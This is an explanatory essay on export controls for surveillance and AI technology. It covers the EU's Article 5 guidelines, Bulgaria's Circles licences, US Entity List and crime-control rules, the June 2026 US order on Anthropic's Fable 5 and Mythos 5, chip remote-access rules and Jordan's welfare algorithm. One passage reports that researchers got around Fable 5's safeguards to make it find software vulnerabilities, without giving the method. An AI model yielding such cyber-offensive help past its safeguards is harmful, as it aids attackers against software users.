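Article 5 of the European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) is meant to cover these unlisted tools. If the national authority tells a company that its product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, the company needs an export licence. A company that is aware of such an intention must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter has grounds to suspect such an intention.

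The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the European Commission also issued as a recommendation, interpret "specially designed" in the definition to mean developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if the product has other uses. Face recognition does not qualify automatically, because people also use it to prove who they are. Software that searches stored video for faces could qualify, but only if its developer designed it specially for covert surveillance. Ordinary cameras in public places do not qualify, even if they are high-resolution, but a whole system that combines cameras with AI might.

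Surveillance is "covert" if people cannot tell that it is happening, or if someone diverts their data to a purpose they don't know about. Oddly, this means that a city that announces cameras to catch thieves and then uses them to find protesters could be conducting covert surveillance, while a city that announces cameras to find protesters might not be, even though its announcement would probably deter more people from protesting.

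### What the seller has to know

Under the guidelines, a company is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough. But the company must take steps to learn about the risks, and Germany's export office warns that deliberately looking away may amount to awareness.

Article 5 sets the threshold for fault at knowledge and is meant to stop companies from avoiding that knowledge. A seller that never asks why a police force wants its software is being careless, even if the police intend to misuse it.

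The guidelines list "red flags" to help sellers assess a deal. These include marketing that promotes a product's potential for covert surveillance, earlier misuse of a similar product, and a buyer with obvious ties to a government that has a record of repression. If a foreign police force asks for software to "identify participants in unauthorised gatherings", the seller knows a good deal about the end use. If the police force cites only "public safety", the seller has to infer the end use from the country's record and conversations with the buyer.

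The test depends heavily on the honesty of a company that wants to make the sale. Human Rights Watch objects that notifying the authority is not in the exporter's interest, and wants companies to publish their risk assessments. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the guidelines mainly clarify when a company should alert the authority. They can help a conscientious exporter, but the companies that the authority most needs to check are the least likely to come forward.

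### Bulgaria's licences

Article 5 should matter less for tools already on the control list, because the authority has to examine each sale anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (June 2026) disclosed how one authority had used that power. The group obtained licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a Bulgaria-based surveillance company affiliated with NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. Bulgaria had licensed exports of four types of Circles products to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, armies and police forces.

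The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* gives details of several licences.

| Buyer | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan's Foreign Intelligence Service | Servers and storage, with a separate licence for a phone-tracking system | More than $42,000 for the servers and storage |
| Serbia's interior ministry | Portable device for monitoring and locating phones | $18,254 |
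| UAE's Signals Intelligence Agency | System for intercepting calls | $10,000 |
| Malaysia's military intelligence | The same interception system, with installation and training | More than $52,000 |

These deals involved phone interception tools and ordinary hardware rather than AI, but they show how the authority applied the rules that would also cover AI surveillance products. The sums were so small that a rule covering only expensive deals would have missed all of them.

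Human Rights Watch checked the files' metadata and matched their export codes with records the Bulgarian economy ministry had released. A licence shows only that a company may export something. The group does not know whether Circles delivered the products, although some news reports described them as sold or shipped. The documents also do not show that anyone used the products unlawfully. The oldest licences, such as the UAE's from 2018, came before the current regulation, but interception systems had needed licences since 2012.

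Bulgaria's economy minister told Human Rights Watch that the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses" and does not allow exports that conflict with the country's human rights commitments. The foreign ministry told Politico that Circles' paperwork listed the intended uses as crime prevention, counter-terrorism and search and rescue. The European Commission replied that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

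Those uses may have been genuine, since even repressive governments have to find kidnappers and people lost in the mountains. But a phone tracker that finds a lost hiker can also find a journalist's source. Officials therefore learn little from a declared end use unless they can check what the buyer does later. In this case the authority knew the product, the buyer and the country, so a better definition of cyber-surveillance would not have changed its decision.

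### What the public can check

The regulation requires the Commission to publish an annual report on exports, which could let outsiders spot bad decisions. The report must cover applications for cyber-surveillance licences and the decisions on them, by item, exporting country and destination. In January 2024, however, the Commission told member states to list the items and the destinations in separate tables.

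Suppose a country licenses an interception system for Norway and a phone extraction tool for Azerbaijan. Its licensing tables would look the same if the two destinations were swapped.

The Commission says that so few companies sell these products that a combined table could reveal who they are. That concern is reasonable in a country with only one exporter, but Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation does not require company names and that lawmakers wanted the public to see which tools went where. The group asked all 27 member states for their data, and seven supplied it. France, Germany, Italy and Spain, all large exporters, were among those that refused or ignored the request.

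Some sales are missing from the data. The Swedish company MSAB exports tools that extract messages and passwords from locked phones, including to India. Sweden's licensing authority says these tools may fall outside the definition because they aren't specially designed for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's tools against critics, though the authorities have been implicated in hacking activists and journalists with spyware.

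The Commission was due to begin reviewing the regulation in 2026 and may propose changes by early 2027. Publishing each licence with its item, destination and type of buyer would be a simple improvement that doesn't require agreement on what "covert" means.

### American controls on repression

The US Commerce Department has an older set of controls aimed at police abuse. It requires licences to export "crime control" items, such as restraints, lie detectors and fingerprint equipment, to most countries, and officials consider the risk of human rights abuses when they review applications. Congress suspended such exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Since 2020, officials have also considered human rights in applications for most other controlled goods.

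But this review happens only if the product needs a licence. In July 2024 the department proposed adding face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance or crowd scanning to the crime control items, a sign of how far the list had fallen behind police practice. The law firm Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* notes that American controls cover only specific surveillance items that the EU also controls. Article 5 is one of the few parts of European export law that reach further than American law.

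The US can also restrict a particular buyer. Companies need a licence to send American goods or technology to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and officials often refuse it. In October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations because of repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region, and the other eight were companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii.

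The listing was aimed at repression, although the US was also in a trade dispute with China at the time. It covers ordinary computer chips as well as surveillance programs, so no one has to decide what a product was designed for. But it restricts only what the listed companies can buy from American suppliers, not what they can sell to other governments, so a police force in a third country could still buy Hikvision cameras.

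The department added NSO Group to the same list in November 2021, after allegations that the company's spyware had targeted civil society. Circles' Bulgarian company is not on the list, according to The Next Web. A government that blacklists companies one at a time has to keep track of their affiliates and successors.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to a language model that customers used over the internet, citing cybersecurity. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

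On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a *deemed export*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationalities.

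*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the government had extended rules about transferring technology to cover merely using it. A customer who asks a hosted model a question receives an answer, but the model stays on the supplier's computers.

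Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was sound. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for widely available software.

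Anthropic argued that the danger was small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, the order denied attackers very little.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it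 also blocks harmless requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Neither the order nor the terms on which it ended focused on repression. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, and they were good enough to help a security agency write files on dissidents. The episode showed that a government can make a supplier withdraw a hosted model within hours, which it cannot do with spyware already installed on a foreign police server. A narrower order could name abusive agencies and require suppliers to refuse them, although an agency that signs up through a consultant would still be hard to spot.

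### Chips that never enter China

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers remote use, in this case of hardware. American controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so some Chinese companies used chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

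The rule is part of the contest between the US and China over advanced AI and its military uses. It could still affect repression indirectly, since state-linked operators have used Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. But matching faces or cross-checking travel records takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, so the rule would have little effect on a police force that already has a working system.

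| Control | Main aim | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 5 | Repression and violations of the laws of war | The product's design and its intended use |
| US crime control rules | Police abuse | The type of product and the destination |
| 2019 Entity List additions over Xinjiang | Repression | The buyer's name |
| June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cybersecurity and national security | The user's nationality |
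| November 2026 chip rule | Rivalry with China | Who gets the computing power |

A rule in the last two rows may stop a Chinese engineer with no connection to the police but not an abusive agency in a friendly country.

### Three sales

Suppose a European company and an American one each offer three products abroad: welfare scoring software for a benefits ministry, face recognition for a city police force, and remote access to a general-purpose language model. None of the buyers is under sanctions.

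Neither company would normally need a licence for the welfare software. Its main purpose is to decide who gets money, so it is not a cyber-surveillance item under EU law, and it is not on the American list of crime control items. Officials would have no reason to ask whether it works. Even with its customs paperwork in order, the ministry could import a formula that wrongly rejects half of the people it should help.

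The face recognition sale is the most difficult case. If a European company developed its software mainly to secretly identify people in stored footage, the software would probably be a cyber-surveillance item. If the police said they wanted to use it to track peaceful protesters, the company would have to notify its national authority.

If the company had instead developed the same software for airport passport checks, its main purpose would be innocent, so Article 5 might not apply even if the police chief explained exactly which protesters he wanted to find. A member state could still restrict the export under Article 9 of the regulation, which allows national controls on unlisted dual-use items for human rights reasons. The EU's AI Act would not help the protesters, because it regulates the European market and the use of AI in Europe, and does not forbid exporting a system for a use that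 is banned in the EU.

This is a serious weakness in the definition. A better rule would require notification whenever a company knows that its product is meant for serious repression, whatever the developer originally intended. The definition could still protect sellers of ordinary software who don't know of any such use. The American seller faces a similar classification problem, but would need a licence if the police force were on the Entity List.

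Remote access to a language model would usually need no licence from either government, because nobody designs a general-purpose model mainly for covert surveillance. It is also unclear how far software export rules apply when the buyer receives only answers. The June 2026 order shows that the American government can make an exception for a particular model. In Mali, a consultant used a subscription to do the engineering for a national surveillance platform, and no export official had to approve the access.

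### Jordan's cash transfers

A loan can spread a system as effectively as a sale. Jordan used World Bank financing to set up a cash transfer programme, first called Takaful, that uses an algorithm to choose which poor families to help. Human Rights Watch (2023), in *Automated Neglect*, criticised the programme for ranking families from least poor to poorest by 57 social and economic indicators.

Some of these indicators are poor proxies for hardship. The formula includes electricity and water use, but a poor family in a badly insulated home may use more electricity than a richer family in a modern flat. Some applicants believed that owning a car had counted against them, although they needed it to get to work or fetch water. The indicators' weights were secret, so a rejected family could not tell which answer had mattered.

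The World Bank argues that a limited budget does more good if it goes to the poorest families. Paying everyone the same would spread the money thinly, and letting local officials choose could invite favouritism. That is a good reason to try to find the poorest families, but it isn't evidence that a particular formula identifies them. Human Rights Watch would prefer benefits that everyone in a broad group can claim, which would avoid most ranking errors but cost more or pay each family less.

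Suppose 100,000 families apply for aid and there is money for 20,000. If the formula picks only 12,000 of the poorest 20,000, then 8,000 very poor families get nothing and 8,000 better-off families get the money instead. Nobody wants to harm the 8,000 poor families, so someone investigating the end use would find only an attempt to reduce poverty.

### Conditions on a sale or a loan

Before paying for a scoring system, a lender could require a test that export officials do not ask for, using local families whose incomes researchers have measured carefully. In the example above, the test would show that the formula misses 40% of the poorest. The lender and the government could then compare the formula with simpler rules, such as paying all families with young children in the poorest districts.

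Requiring test results would be useful for police sales too, though mainly to guard against carelessness. A face search that works well on Italian passport photographs may do badly on dim footage from another country. If the buyer might be repressive, an exporting government would do better to ask who controls the watch list and refuse the licence if the answer is bad.

Training also suits careless buyers better. The Malaysian package in the Bulgarian licences included it, and there the trainees worked for military intelligence.

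Appeal rights need funding. If 2,000 wrongly rejected families win their appeals and the budget stays fixed, the programme has to drop 2,000 other families or refuse to pay the winners. Part of a loan could be reserved for successful appeals. The loan terms could also require the government to tell each family which facts lowered its rank.

A lender usually has more power than a seller to enforce such conditions because it pays in instalments. It can ask for a new test each year and hold back money if the results get worse. But stopping the whole loan would hurt the families who depend on the payments. It would be better to withhold only the money for the software and keep paying families under a simpler rule until the formula is fixed.

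Conditions can also be unfair to poorer buyers. An independent test that costs $200,000 adds 1% to the cost of a $20 million project but 20% to that of a $1 million one. A small country might buy an untested system from another supplier or go without. Lenders could pay for the tests and share test methods between countries, but not the results, because a formula that works in Jordan may fail in Morocco.

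### Do controls stop repressive buyers?

Companies often argue that refusing a sale only sends the buyer to a rival. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this in face recognition. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. If a Chinese supplier can deliver an equally good system the following month, a European company's refusal protects hardly anyone.

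Refusing an export license can matter even when a company in another country is willing to sell a similar product. The replacement may be worse and takes time to install, and the buyer loses the original seller's updates and technical help. Even if the other company makes the sale, a government has good reason not to license a tool that it expects the police to use for torture or arbitrary arrest. Rival sellers do limit what one country's controls can achieve, which is a reason for governments to coordinate them.

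Competition moves especially quickly in AI. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a leading American model on important cybersecurity tests as the Fable 5 controls ended. A government that blocks one company's model for a few weeks may therefore mainly inconvenience that company's honest customers.

Downloadable models are harder still to control. Export officials can restrict a model before its developer releases it, but they cannot recall copies that thousands of people already have. American rules also generally exempt published software. Requiring a licence for each download would burden students and exiled journalists, while a state agency could get the model through a front company. Controls on named agencies, or on the specialised surveillance software built around these models, are likely to be more practical.

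Export controls sometimes change what a buyer can get. FinFisher, a German-made spyware product, had been found in countries including Egypt, Bahrain and Ethiopia. German prosecutors investigated its maker over alleged unlicensed exports to Turkey. The company became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers the following year. The insolvency removed one supplier, but governments could still buy from NSO Group and others.

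Chip controls may have a larger effect because so few companies make the best chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources on the plans of Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips through overseas data centres. The forecast comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and it concerns a developer rather than a police force.

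The Xinjiang listings are harder to assess. They made it more difficult for the listed companies to buy American parts, but Hikvision and SenseTime stayed in business, and the Xinjiang police already had a working platform. No public count shows how many searches or detentions the listings prevented, if any.

The best evidence on European controls would come from tracking buyers after officials refused their applications, to see whether each buyer got a similar tool elsewhere, how long that took and how well the tool worked. Nobody outside the licensing authorities can do this now, because the Commission's tables give the number and value of refusals but not the buyers' countries.
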